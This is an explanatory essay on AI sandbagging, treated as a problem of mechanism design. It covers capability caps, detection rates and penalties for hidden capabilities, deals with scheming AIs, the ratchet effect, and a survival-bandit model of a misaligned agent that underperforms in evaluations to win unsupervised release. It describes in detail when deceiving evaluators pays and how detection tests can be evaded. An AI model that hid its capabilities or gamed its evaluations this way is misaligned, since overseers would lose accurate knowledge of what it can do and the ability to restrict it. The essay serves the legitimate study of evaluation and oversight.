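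An AI may gain from hiding its capabilities and then disobeying, even if neither step would benefit it alone. A system that hides its capabilities and then behaves exactly like a weak one may gain nothing, and a system that reports honestly may face restrictions that rule out disobedience. An evaluator that checked for each kind of misbehaviour separately could therefore miss the combination that benefits the AI. A sound rule has to make honesty followed by obedience at least as good for the AI as any false report followed by the best actions available to it.

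Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle holds in this setting. Given any rule, however complicated, the evaluator can work out how each type would respond to it, then write a new rule that asks for the AI's type and carries out that response on its behalf. Lying under the new rule would amount to copying another type's behaviour under the old one. Transitivity ensures that the AI could have sent that type's messages under the old rule, and it had already rejected that option. The evaluator can therefore limit its search to rules under which systems report honestly and obey.

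### Caps on what a system may do

Bergemann and colleagues apply this theory to sandbagging in an example where the evaluator can only limit what a system may do. The situation calls for some level of action θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, θ could be the amount of money a job needs. The system sees θ, but the evaluator does not.

The evaluator wants the action a to equal θ, and its loss is (a − θ)². The system prefers an action higher by b, its bias, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². Its capability c, which is at most 1, is the highest action it can take. The evaluator knows the function b(c) that relates bias to capability, and b(c) never exceeds 1/2 or c.

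The evaluator caps the system's action, for example with a spending limit, and the cap can depend on the capability the system has demonstrated. The system then takes the lowest of its preferred action θ + b(c), its ability limit c, and the cap.

Suppose for the moment that the evaluator knows c. Raising the cap slightly makes a difference only when the cap is holding the system back. Sometimes the job needs more than the cap allows, and a higher cap helps. At other times the job needs less, and a higher cap lets the system overshoot further. Averaged over all values of θ, a small increase in the cap changes the evaluator's payoff at the rate

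(1 − cap)² − b²

as long as the cap is above b. The gain and the harm balance at a cap of 1 − b, so a system with a bias of 0.25 should get a cap of 0.75. If the system can't reach that level, its own ability is the effective limit. The best cap with full information is therefore the smaller of c and 1 − b(c).

Now suppose that only the system knows its capability c. It can claim any capability up to c but no higher, and a higher cap can only help it, since it can always choose to do less. A schedule of caps is therefore truthful if and only if the cap never falls as demonstrated capability rises. If some lower claim came with a higher cap, the system would make that claim. Otherwise, it gains nothing by claiming less than c.

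This condition assumes no cap exceeds the capability it applies to. Suppose a system that demonstrates 0.6 receives a cap of 0.8. A system whose capability really is 0.6 cannot use the extra room, but a stronger one could claim 0.6 and then act at 0.8, which is a double deviation. Lowering the cap to 0.6 does not restrict the honest system and makes the false claim less attractive.

### How bias changes with capability

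Proposition 3 of the paper identifies the best truthful schedule. An evaluation can give the evaluator its full-information payoff if and only if the full-information cap, the smaller of c and 1 − b(c), never falls as capability rises. This depends on how bias changes with capability.

If more capable systems are less biased, they should get looser caps. A strong system then has no reason to hide its capability, because claiming less would bring a tighter cap. A weak and more biased system would prefer the looser cap but can't demonstrate the capability required to get it. The evaluator can therefore set caps as if it already knew each system's capability.

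If more capable systems are more biased, the evaluator may want to tighten the cap as capability rises, which gives strong systems a reason to hide. The best it can do is apply one common cap to every system, and Bergemann and colleagues show that the evaluation adds nothing to this. If the common cap a\* binds on some systems, it satisfies

a\* = 1 − √(average of b² among systems with c above a\*).

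The average covers only systems that the cap could hold back, since it has no effect on the others.

Bias might also rise with capability and then fall, so that systems of middling ability are the most biased. The evaluator then has to give the same cap to some of the systems in the middle range, but it can loosen the cap for very capable systems, which can prove that they are beyond that range. To find the best schedule, Bergemann and colleagues use a procedure called ironing. They replace the curve of b² against capability with z(c), the closest curve by least squares that never rises, while keeping each cap within the system's ability. The best cap is then 1 − √z(c).

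The paper plots an example of each relationship. If capability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the formulas give roughly these caps:

| Bias as capability rises | Cap with full information | Best truthful cap |
|---|---|---|
| Falls, b = 0.5 − 0.4c | Equals c up to 0.83, then climbs to 0.90 | The same |
| Rises, b = 0.4c − 0.1 | Equals c up to 0.79, then drops to 0.70 | Equals c up to 0.75, then stays at 0.75 |
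| Rises, then falls, b = 0.08 + 1.6x(1 − x) with x = 2c − 1 | Climbs to 0.62, drops to 0.52, then climbs to 0.92 | Equals c up to 0.57, stays at 0.57 until c is 0.84, then climbs to 0.92 |

If bias is the same at every capability, a single cap of 1 − b gives the evaluator as much as it could get with full information. The evaluator therefore has no reason to test for capability, even though no system would benefit from hiding it.

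### A weak system and a strong one

An example with two systems illustrates the case of rising bias. Suppose the evaluator is equally likely to face a weaker system, with c = 0.6 and b = 0.1, or a stronger one, with c = 1.0 and b = 0.5. With full information, the evaluator would cap the weaker system at 0.6, its full capability, and the stronger one at 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

If the evaluator announces these caps, the stronger system claims to be the weaker one and gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. A truthful rule needs a cap for the stronger system at least as high as the cap for the weaker one. The evaluator could meet this condition by lowering the weaker system's cap to 0.5 or by raising the stronger system's cap to 0.6. The average losses show which is better:

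| Rule | Weaker system acts up to | Stronger system acts up to | Evaluator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0550 |
| Common cap of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0573 |
| Common cap of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0647 |
| No cap | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0967 |

A common cap of 0.6 is the best truthful rule, far better than no cap and nearly as good as full information. If the evaluator instead announces the full-information caps and the stronger system sandbags, that system also ends up with a cap of 0.6. The loss is the same, but the evaluator wrongly believes it has deployed a weak system. Under the common cap, the stronger system gains nothing by hiding its capability, so the evaluator can learn what it is, provided the evaluator doesn't use that knowledge to tighten the cap.

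The weaker system keeps its full freedom here only because strong systems are not too common. If nine in ten systems were strong, the average of b² would be 0.226 and the best common cap would fall to about 0.52. The weaker system would then lose some of its freedom because of the stronger ones, just as the low-risk insurance customers lose some of their coverage because of the high-risk ones.

### Real safety frameworks tighten as capability rises

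Bergemann and colleagues treat published safety policies as mechanisms of this kind, since each is a public rule that determines what is permitted based on evaluation results. They quote Anthropic's 2024 policy, which requires "increasingly strict demonstrations of safety" at higher risk levels, and OpenAI's 2025 policy, under which models that reach its High threshold can't be deployed until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. Google's current framework has the same general form.

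These policies violate the monotone-permission condition if an AI wants the freedom they take away, because a lower score then brings more of it. A developer could restore the condition by applying the same safeguards to every model, but this would burden many harmless products. It could also give capable models the same freedom as weaker ones, but this would undo much of what the policies are for.

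But the condition concerns what the AI values, and safeguards need not reduce that. Many safeguards are aimed at people, such as filters that stop users from getting help with growing pathogens and security that stops thieves from taking the model's weights. An AI that only wanted many people to use it would lose little from either, so it would have no reason to hide its knowledge of biology. It would lose much more if its developer released it only to a small group of vetted customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber.

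An evaluator that knew what a system valued could leave those things alone and restrict only other things more tightly as capability rose. Evaluators usually don't know this, and the most worrying system is one that wants to do what the safeguards prevent. A system that wanted to break into other computers would directly lose something it valued if its network access were limited, so the monotone-permission condition would apply in full.

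### Promises about deployment

Bergemann and colleagues also assume that the evaluator can commit to its rule. Public safety policies look like such commitments, but in them developers mostly promise to restrict models that prove dangerous. Commercial pressure may tempt a developer to break that promise, but the evaluator in the two-type game would restrict such models without any commitment, since restriction is its best response to a high score. To stop a capable system from hiding its ability, the evaluator would have to promise either to hold back systems that it believed harmless or not to tighten the rules for a system that had just shown a dangerous ability, and it would later want to break either promise.

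An AI that has learned from experience, or from its training data, that evaluators break such promises would discount them. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and that a designer might revise its rule in response to an AI's past actions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to types that change over time and to rewards in the form of later permissions. It separates what an AI can do from what the designer authorises it to do. But the designer still commits in advance to a rule covering every possible history, so the model does not explain how a developer could make such a promise believable.

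### When nobody knows how bias and capability are related

The choice between a common cap and one that varies with the score depends on b(c), which the evaluator in the example knows but real evaluators do not. Bergemann and colleagues mention that more capable systems might converge on human values or might be more misaligned, but their theory doesn't favour either possibility. If an evaluator wrongly believed that bias fell with capability, it would give its loosest caps to the most biased systems. No system would need to sandbag, because a high score would bring the freedom it wanted.

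Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, analyse a problem in which the designer assumes no such link. An AI recommends which patients should receive a risky treatment. The designer does not know whether the AI wants to help the designer or to do as much harm as possible. The designer controls how much influence the AI has by choosing which facts about patients to show it.

Suppose that 25 per cent of patients need the treatment and that the designer would treat nobody without the AI. The designer shows the AI only one attribute, which separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest. A helpful AI can then improve care for at most 1 per cent of patients, and a harmful one can cause at most 1 per cent to be treated by mistake. Showing the AI more would increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm, so a designer who worries enough about the worst case shows it nothing.

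This approach resembles a common cap. The limit on the AI's influence doesn't depend on its test performance, so the AI can't loosen the limit by performing badly. But a trustworthy and capable AI can't gain more influence either, although it could in Bergemann and colleagues' example if bias fell with capability.

### Rewards, and the cost of hiding

Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised, and several of the simplifications affect the sandbagging result. They consider only caps, although other ways of limiting actions can sometimes do slightly better. They also use a squared loss on a scale from 0 to 1, which keeps every mistake fairly mild. This is partly why the loss under the common cap (0.0573) is so close to the full-information loss (0.0550), so the comparison is a poor guide to abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

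The example also lets the evaluator grant or refuse permissions but not offer rewards. In the paper's general model, the evaluator can attach a reward to a report, which greatly weakens the case for a common cap. Rewards can offset the gains from lying unless those gains form a loop, with A and B each gaining by posing as the other. No such loop exists if systems differ in capability and can only claim to be weaker than they are.

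In the two-system illustration, the stronger system's own average loss is 0.333 under a cap of 0.5 and 0.243 under a cap of 0.6, so it gains about 0.09 by hiding its strength. A reward worth slightly more than 0.09 to it, given only to systems that demonstrate a capability of 1.0, would make it willing to reveal its strength and accept the tighter cap. The weaker system could not claim the reward because it could not pass the test. The evaluator could then use the full-information caps of 0.6 for the weaker system and 0.5 for the stronger one, provided it could find a safe reward that the stronger system valued that much.

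The example also assumes that a system loses nothing by hiding its ability. If the stronger system lost more than 0.09 by hiding, it would reveal its ability under the full-information caps without any reward. Similarly, in the two-type game, the evaluator can favour low scorers by up to k/V without inducing the stronger system to hide. How far a deployment rule can tighten as capability rises therefore depends on what a system would lose by hiding its ability and gain by revealing it.

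## When hiding a capability stops paying

In the two-type game, a capable system that hides its ability gives up only k, because nobody checks its low score. Suppose the evaluator now gives every low-scoring system a second test, which exposes a concealing system with probability d, the detection rate. To keep the algebra short, assume the test never flags an honest system.

A capable system now has to compare being exposed by the test with showing its ability from the start. Let F be its loss on exposure and h its payoff from honest disclosure, both measured against ordinary restriction, which is still worth 0. (Here h no longer stands for the probability that a capable system hides.) The evaluator openly deploys any system that scores low and is not exposed by the second test.

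Hiding then brings V with probability 1 − d and −F with probability d, and costs k either way. Its average value is

(1 − d)V − dF − k,

and the system has no reason to hide once this is no more than h. Rearranging gives the detection rate that deterrence requires:

d ≥ (V − k − h)/(V + F).

If V is 1 and hiding costs nothing, the condition gives these rates:

| Loss if exposed, F | Payoff from disclosure, h | Detection rate needed |
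|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% |

In the first row, even a test that exposes 99 out of 100 concealing systems deters none of them. The 99 are restricted, as they would have been if they had shown the capability, and the one the test misses gets open deployment.

The same thing happens whenever the evaluator treats an exposed system the same as an honest one. The system then gets h whether it is honest or caught hiding, and hiding gives it a chance of something better. No imperfect test can deter such a system unless hiding itself lowers its payoff. With the earlier k of 0.2, the rate in the first row falls from 100 to 80 per cent.

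Toll roads have the same problem. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates penalties with the example of Virginia, where drivers who evade a toll must pay the toll plus an administrative fee of up to $100. Without the fee, drivers would lose nothing by trying to get through free.

An AI developer could easily end up restricting models that have a dangerous capability without penalising them for hiding it. A framework like Google's assigns safeguards according to the capability a model has reached. If the developer does nothing more, a model found to have hidden a dangerous capability comes under the same safeguards as one that displayed it.

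### What an AI could lose

To raise F above zero, the evaluator needs a treatment that the system likes less than ordinary restriction. Deletion, retraining that changes the system's goals, and a ban on even its harmless uses are candidates, but each is a loss only to a system that cares about it. A system that wants only to finish its current task, for example, has no reason to mind being deleted afterwards.

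Bergemann and colleagues interpret an AI's preferences in two ways. The first is literal, and treats preferences as the rewards the system received in training. Penalties would then be easy to arrange, and one of the paper's benchmark results treats rewards as free and unlimited, because raising a number in training need not cost money. The second uses "preferences" as shorthand for a consistent pattern of choices. An evaluator would then have to infer what the system avoids from its behaviour, and a system that hides its abilities may hide this too. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences that emerge from training are often opaque. A developer that gives a low reward to a model caught hiding a capability may therefore change the model's later behaviour even if avoiding low rewards was not among its preferences while it was hiding the capability.

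Harsh treatment of honest systems can also give them a motive to hide capabilities. *Propensities Please* (2026) used this motive in a sandbagging test. The prompt told a model that its goal was to help as many users as possible, and that a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would lead to modifications that stopped it from pursuing that goal. A note before each question added that models scoring above a ceiling would have the capability removed. The test shows how a safety measure can threaten something a system values, but it can't show whether the threat alone would have been enough to cause sandbagging, because the prompt also told the model to underperform covertly.

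A threat of this kind makes h negative in the inequality. Suppose modification lowers the system's payoff by 1, and the developer modifies both honest high scorers and exposed concealers. Then h is −1, F is 1, and the required detection rate is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 100 per cent. The penalty achieves nothing because honest high scorers receive it too. To lower the rate to 50 per cent, the developer must either raise F to 3 or restrict honest systems instead of modifying them. Restricting them is gentler and probably easier, as long as it is enough to keep a capable system safe.

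### Paying for disclosure

The evaluator can also raise h by giving honest systems something they value, provided it can do so safely. Open deployment, which systems hide their capabilities to get, is therefore not a sensible reward. If h were a 50 per cent chance of open deployment, the evaluator would lose an average of 4.5 on each capable system in the earlier numbers, where C is 9. With 30 per cent of systems capable, its payoff would be 0.70 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65 per system, which is worse than restricting everything.

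The most developed proposal is *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. A schemer is an AI that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Redwood suggests that developers offer such an AI a donation to a foundation whose trustees would represent its interests. In return, the AI would stop undermining the developer's work, including by sabotaging capability evaluations. As the developer confirmed that it was cooperating, the AI could spend part of the money on anything harmless. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept the deal.

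Redwood expects some early schemers to accept because their alternatives are poor. A system may gain little from staying hidden if it is too weak to take control of its developer and expects a more capable successor to replace it soon. Its V in the inequality is then small, so a modest h is enough.

Stronger systems could demand more than people can offer. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that believes it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and values resources in proportion to their amount. To keep it from rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. If the AI were risk-averse, they could offer less. For example, if it valued resources at their square root, like the insurance customers earlier, a 50 per cent chance of 100 units would be worth 5 to it, the same as 25 units for certain.

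It is easier to pay an AI to reveal a capability than to reveal other things about itself, because it can prove the capability immediately by scoring high on a hard practical task. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* lists an end to sandbagging on easily checked tasks among the things people could verify soon after paying for them. By contrast, a comment on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that an AI might confess to being misaligned and have no convincing evidence to offer, and suggests paying something for the admission and more for proof.

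Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* calls it an open question whether models want anything at all, but also reports the view that this doesn't matter if an offer changes their behaviour. *A taxonomy of barriers* similarly requires only that the AI behave better when people make the offer, and that its behaviour depend on whether they seem likely to honour it. A thermostat fails this test, while a language model might pass it in some contexts and fail in others.

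### Whether the AI could believe the offer

A promised reward discourages hiding only to the extent that the AI trusts the promise. If the AI thinks the evaluator will deliver the reward with probability r, rh replaces h in the inequality. With V = 1, F = 0 and a promised reward of 0.5, the detection rate needed to deter hiding falls to 50 per cent if the AI fully trusts the promise, but only to 80 per cent if it thinks the promise has a 40 per cent chance of being kept.

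An AI has good reasons to distrust an offer of payment, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* divides them into three kinds. The AI may doubt that the offer is real, since its developer controls almost everything it sees and can even train false beliefs into it. It may expect people to take the payment back, since it has no legal personhood and can't own property or enforce a contract. And it may worry, as a human might, that people who sincerely make a promise today will have different incentives later.

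Redwood also regards credible commitment as the main bottleneck. Its foundation is meant to let the AI trust the trustees instead of the developer, although Redwood concedes that binding the trustees legally could be hard. A history of kept promises would also help, but researchers regularly put models in invented situations to see how they behave. A model that has learned about this practice may suspect that the offer is another experiment and that the payment will never arrive.

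Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that companies adopt a fixed phrase, an "honesty string", and promise never to deceive a model in a message that contains it. They would publish the phrase so that models learned about it in training, and filter it out of ordinary users' messages so that outsiders couldn't misuse it. The proposal also includes compensating AIs that are harmed by helping, especially if someone had deceived them about their situation. Both policies would have to be in place before the developer needed them, because a model couldn't tell a promise first announced during an evaluation from a trick.

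*A taxonomy of barriers* is more optimistic about payments that are immediate and irreversible, because the AI then doesn't have to trust anyone's future conduct. Such payments suit capability disclosure well, since the evaluator can confirm a high score at once and doesn't need to hold the payment in escrow. It is harder to say what the payment would be, because people could take back money in an account.

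The system also gives up its bargaining position when it shows what it can do. *Agenda*, a research plan on trading with partially misaligned AIs, asks what would stop either side from walking away and acting on information it had just received. It suggests a secure "negotiation box" in which two trusted AI delegates, one for each side, reach an agreement and publish it. The developer then wipes the delegates' memories. An agreement about sandbagging would have to settle both the reward and the restrictions that follow a high score. An AI that expected the developer to tighten those restrictions later would subtract the difference from h.

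### How often to check, and how hard to punish

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gave economists their standard account of deterrence. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of the alternatives. If the offence brings Y and leads with probability p to a punishment worth f, its expected utility is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

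where U is the value the person puts on an amount of income. The AI's choice has the same form, with d in place of p, V in place of Y, and V + F in place of f, because exposure costs the system both the deployment it hoped for and the penalty.

Only the product pf matters to a risk-neutral offender. Police and courts cost money, so the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely severely. In the AI game, a test that exposes only 1 per cent of concealing systems would still deter them if F were 99 times V.

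Becker also explains why governments might not want this. Many judges believe that certainty of detection deters more than severity, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested the same. In his model, this implies that offenders like taking risks. Prison also harms the offender and requires guards and buildings, whereas a fine moves money from one person to another. Judges or juries may be unwilling to convict if the sentence is very harsh.

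Each of these points applies to AI, some more strongly. Nobody knows whether a given model behaves as if it liked or disliked risk. Deleting a model destroys a product that was expensive to train, so a developer would be reluctant to carry out the threat based on one test, and the AI might guess this. If the test can flag honest systems by mistake, they will sometimes receive the extreme penalty.

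*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows that a contract's penalty for misreporting must be at least as large as the gain from misreporting divided by the chance of detection. Any fixed penalty therefore becomes too small as that chance approaches zero. A system that gains 1 by hiding a capability and has a 50 per cent chance of being detected requires a penalty of 2, while one that gains only 0.4 but has a 10 per cent chance requires a penalty of 4. A penalty just large enough to deter the first system would not deter the second, even though the second has less to gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies a similar condition to language-model agents that submit proposals for audit, and finds that imperfect, intermittent audits can still discipline them.

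Checking is also expensive, and a separate branch of economics studies this. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), people's circumstances remain private unless somebody pays to verify them. This helps explain why so much lending is simple debt. A lender has no reason to inspect the books of a borrower who repays in full, so it pays for an inspection only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) traces later work in this tradition, including a 1987 model by Border and Sobel in which the authorities set payments and audit rates together to stop people from under-reporting their wealth.

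A model that scores low is like a borrower who claims to have no money. By the same logic, an evaluator should spend its most expensive tests on low scorers, since a high score already shows that a model has the capability. Google's framework instead concentrates on models already rated capable. This is sensible for designing safeguards, but it means that models hiding a capability are the least likely to be caught.

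Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how little checking is enough. Students sit an exam at home and report their own scores, and the teacher can call some of them in to retake it under supervision. The teacher guarantees everybody a minimum grade γ and doesn't check anyone who claims no more than that. A student who claims a higher grade t faces a check with probability

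(t − γ)/(t + ξ),

where −ξ is the grade for cheats. This is the deterrence inequality again: t is the prize for a successful lie, γ the payoff from honesty, ξ the penalty, and lying itself is free. A claim of 0.9 with a guarantee of 0.5 calls for a check 44 per cent of the time if cheats get zero, and 21 per cent of the time if they get −1. Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme can check fewer students and also grade them more accurately, as long as it makes honesty every student's best policy and never marks an honest student down. If cheats get zero and some students deserve zero, accurate grades require the teacher to check everybody, which corresponds to the first row of the table.

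The comparison fails in one important respect, because students exaggerate their ability while a sandbagging AI understates it. A supervised exam exposes students who can't answer the harder questions, but the AI can fail a second exam as easily as the first. Repeating the evaluation under stricter conditions may therefore add nothing to d. The second test has to elicit the ability without the system's cooperation, for instance through further training.

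Das and colleagues study a principal who announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of claim. The agents then play whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal. Even then, higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave the principal worse off. A successful lie is worth the same to every agent, so the agents who lie are those with the lowest payoffs from telling the truth.

When AI systems differ in how much they value open deployment, a similar threshold separates those that show their ability from those that hide it. With a detection rate of 50 per cent, F = 1 and no reward, systems that value open deployment at less than 1 show their ability and the rest hide it. The test therefore deters the systems with the weakest motives first. The systems that still hide are those with the most to gain, and they may include the ones that would do the most damage.

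The advance announcement matters in both models. If deterrence works, every capable system scores high and the second test never finds anything. An evaluator that pays for each test will be tempted to stop running it, and once systems expect that, hiding a capability becomes worthwhile again. This promise is still easier to keep than the one behind the deployment lottery, because the evaluator only has to keep paying for tests that find nothing, while the lottery required it to hold back systems it knew to be harmless.

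Random audits make most sense for a tax office with millions of returns. A developer that releases a few large models a year can test every low scorer, and its detection rate then depends on how good the test is. If an intensive test exposes 80 per cent of concealing systems, running it on 62.5 per cent of low scorers gives a detection rate, d, of 0.5, while running it on all of them gives 0.8, the highest rate that auditing with this test can reach.

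### Catching systems that the test does not deter

A test can be worth running even if it doesn't deter concealment. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 systems are capable, with no penalty, no reward and no cost of hiding. A test that detects 80 per cent of concealment deters nobody, so all 300 hide. The test exposes 240 of them and leaves 60 among the clean low scorers. That is the same mix as when only one capable system in five had a reason to hide, so the evaluator again deploys every clean low scorer and earns 0.16 per system instead of 0. If the detection rate were below about 74 per cent, too many capable systems would remain among the clean low scorers for the evaluator to deploy them.

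Deterrence is worth much more where it is possible. With a penalty of F = 1, a test that exposes just over half of concealing systems is enough to make all 300 capable systems show their ability. The evaluator restricts them, deploys the 700 harmless systems and earns 0.70 per system. This test is less accurate but more than four times as valuable, because the penalty makes the capable systems reveal themselves.

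But deterrence depends on what the system believes. A system that puts the detection rate at 30 per cent will hide its capability even if the test catches 80 per cent of sandbaggers, and a system that overestimates a weak test will be honest even though hiding would have paid off. An evaluator that wants to deter sandbagging should therefore publicise its test and penalties, although this may help a capable system prepare. Keeping the test secret gives up deterrence but may catch more of the systems that sandbag. Detection also works on systems that don't weigh consequences, such as a model that learned to underperform by accident during training.

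The evaluator also learns more from catching a system than from deterring one. When the test catches a system, the evaluator learns both its capability and its willingness to deceive, and the developer can study how the deception worked. Deterrence reveals only the capability, because a deterred system scores exactly like a capable system that never considered hiding, even if it would have hidden from a slightly weaker test.

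## Repeated evaluations and later treatment

Developers usually evaluate a model more than once, and they evaluate its successors too. A high score today can bring tighter restrictions for years, so a capable system whose goals extend over those years has more to lose by showing its ability than it would if it were tested only once. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

### The factory that met its target

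Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, traces the problem to Soviet planning. If a factory met its production target, the planners raised the target for later years, which gave the manager a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this way of setting targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. The manager weighs a bigger reward now against harder targets later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, give the example of office workers, who face the same choice because a fast typist soon gets more typing than anybody else. They analyse what happens when the planner cannot promise to keep the target unchanged.

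In their model, a planner and a factory deal with each other for two years, and only the factory knows whether it is strong or weak. In an example with invented numbers, the planner pays 1 for each unit produced, less a fixed charge. A weak factory earns the most by making one unit, at a cost of 0.5. A strong one earns the most by making two units, at a cost of 1, although it could make a single unit for 0.25. The planner wants to keep weak factories open, so it sets the charge at 0.5, which takes all of a weak factory's profit and leaves a strong factory with 0.5.

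If a strong factory makes two units in the first year, the planner learns that it is strong and raises its charge to 1 in the second year, which leaves it no profit that year. If it makes only one unit, it earns 0.25 less in the first year, but a planner who takes it for a weak factory keeps the charge at 0.5, so it earns 0.5 in the second year. All strong factories will therefore produce honestly only if they value next year's profit at no more than half of this year's. If they value it more, some or all of them will hide their strength by making one unit.

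The planner can discourage hiding by paying more in the first year. In this example, raising the payment from 1 to about 1.41 per unit doubles the cost of hiding to 0.5, enough to make strong factories reveal themselves even if they value both years equally. Freixas and colleagues also find cases where the planner does best by offering first-year terms so poor that weak factories close, which means a strong factory can pass for weak only by closing too.

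An AI under evaluation is in the strong factory's position if a high score leads to tighter restrictions later. Any reward for showing a capability then has to make up for everything the system expects to lose afterwards, which is more the longer it expects to be deployed. The harsher remedy corresponds to restricting every low scorer for a while, which makes hiding a capability less attractive but also restricts harmless systems.

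*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments with people in which the ratchet effect was substantial when firms and workers faced no competition, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated it. This is not much help with AI, because an AI normally has to accept whatever restrictions its developer sets, whereas a worker whose employer raises the target can look for another employer.

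### A survival game with a running total

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) studies an AI that takes a series of tests. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs. In a survival bandit, the game also ends if the agent's running total falls too low. The paper reverses this condition, so the agent has to keep its total from getting too high.

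The evaluation lasts T rounds. In each round the agent takes an action and receives a random score for how dangerous the result is. In the model, the agent is misaligned and its reward equals this score. If its total reaches a threshold h\*, the evaluator shuts it down or retrains it, and the agent loses everything it has earned. If the total is still below h\* after T rounds, the evaluator releases the agent for T' unsupervised rounds. The agent then takes its favourite action every time, earning μ per round on average.

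During the evaluation, the agent therefore values two things: the points it can still earn in the tests, and its chance of surviving them multiplied by T'μ. Suppose its total is already close to the threshold, and the safest action improves its chance of survival by at least β over any alternative. Dyer and colleagues prove that it will take the safest action if

β × (total so far + T'μ) ≥ ε,

where ε is the most that any other action could add to its expected reward from the remaining tests. The bracket contains what the agent would lose by crossing the threshold. It grows with T', so an agent that expects a long unsupervised period will give up more points to reach it. With T' = 100 and μ = 78.4, even one extra percentage point of survival is worth about 78 points, or an average round of its favourite action.

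The simulations use T = 50 and five actions, with average scores of 78.4, 54.9, 53, 25 and 2.4. Individual scores range from 0 for a totally safe answer to 90 for an extremely dangerous one. Three extremely dangerous answers are enough to end the agent's run at the strict threshold of 200, compared with twelve at the lenient threshold of 1,000. Dyer and colleagues computed the best strategy for unsupervised periods of 100, 1,000 and 100,000 rounds.

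The agent sandbagged in every case. At the strict threshold, it soon turned to the weakest action and mostly stayed with it. At the lenient threshold, it took its favourite action for roughly the first 5 to 10 rounds and then mixed in weaker ones. In the example runs with a longer unsupervised period, it stopped taking its favourite action slightly earlier and then switched more often between weak and strong actions. Unlike the capable system in the two-type game, this agent shows its ability in some rounds and hides it in others.

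### Detecting the strategy from the scores

The model predicts how a sandbagger's scores should develop, so Dyer and colleagues can build a statistical test that needs only the sequence of scores. The test compares how likely that sequence would be from an agent playing the best sandbagging strategy and from an honestly weak agent, which takes the weakest action in every round. It clears the agent if the sequence is sufficiently more likely to be produced by an honestly weak agent than by a sandbagger. If both descriptions are exactly right, no other test can clear more honest agents while missing the same share of sandbaggers.

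Dyer and colleagues tried the test on 10,000 simulated runs of each kind. They plot how the two errors trade off instead of giving a single detection rate and false-positive rate. At a threshold of 500, the test was almost perfect for a wide range of unsupervised periods, including one of 10²⁰⁰ rounds. At thresholds of 200 and 100, it worked reasonably well for short periods and got worse as the period grew. The paper is inconsistent about a threshold of 100 with 100 unsupervised rounds, rating the test both reasonably good and almost useless.

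The rules of the game help to explain this pattern. With a threshold of 500, an agent that has 120 points and four rounds left can't fail, because even four scores of 90 would bring it only to 480. However much it values release, it can safely take its favourite action in all four rounds, and those late high scores reveal its capability. A threshold of 100 almost never allows this, so an agent that badly wants release takes the weakest action nearly all the time and scores much the same as a weak agent. But with the paper's score distributions, an honest agent that could only take the weakest action would still reach 100 points, and so fail, in about 55 per cent of evaluations.

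The late burst of high scores happens only because the agent values the points it scores in the test. An agent that cared only about release would have no reason to take the favourite action, even when doing so was safe. It could imitate a weak agent throughout, and the test would not distinguish the two.

The tester also needs the score distribution of every action, the threshold and the length of unsupervised deployment that the agent expects, and a correct description of honest weakness. It doesn't need access to the model's weights or to know which action the agent took. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and sandbag in a less recognisable way.

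One proposal is to make sandbagging easier to detect by keeping the AI from knowing how strict the threshold is, or how long it might later act freely. This could work once, but it conflicts with rewarding the AI for disclosure, which depends on the AI's trust.

### The more a result counts, the less it can be trusted

Tian gives a simpler account of the same incentive. A system chooses how well to perform on an evaluation, up to its true capability, and underperforming costs it half the square of the shortfall. The evaluator sees the performance perfectly but lets it affect deployment only with probability ω. When the result counts, each extra point of performance lowers the chance of deployment by ν. The system values deployment at V and discounts the future by a factor δ. Its best performance is

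capability − δVων,

or zero if that is negative. If results never affect deployment, or the system places no value on deployment, it performs at full capability. Otherwise its shortfall grows in proportion to how often the evaluator uses the result and how strongly it reacts.

For example, suppose ν is 0.5 and a system has a capability of 0.8, values deployment at 1 and doesn't discount the future. It performs at 0.8 if the evaluator never uses the result, at 0.55 if the evaluator uses it half the time, and at 0.3 if the evaluator always uses it. The test is equally accurate in all three cases. Tian therefore separates how much an evaluator can observe from how much it acts on. A better test can't harm an evaluator that is free to ignore the results, but acting on the results more often can harm it.

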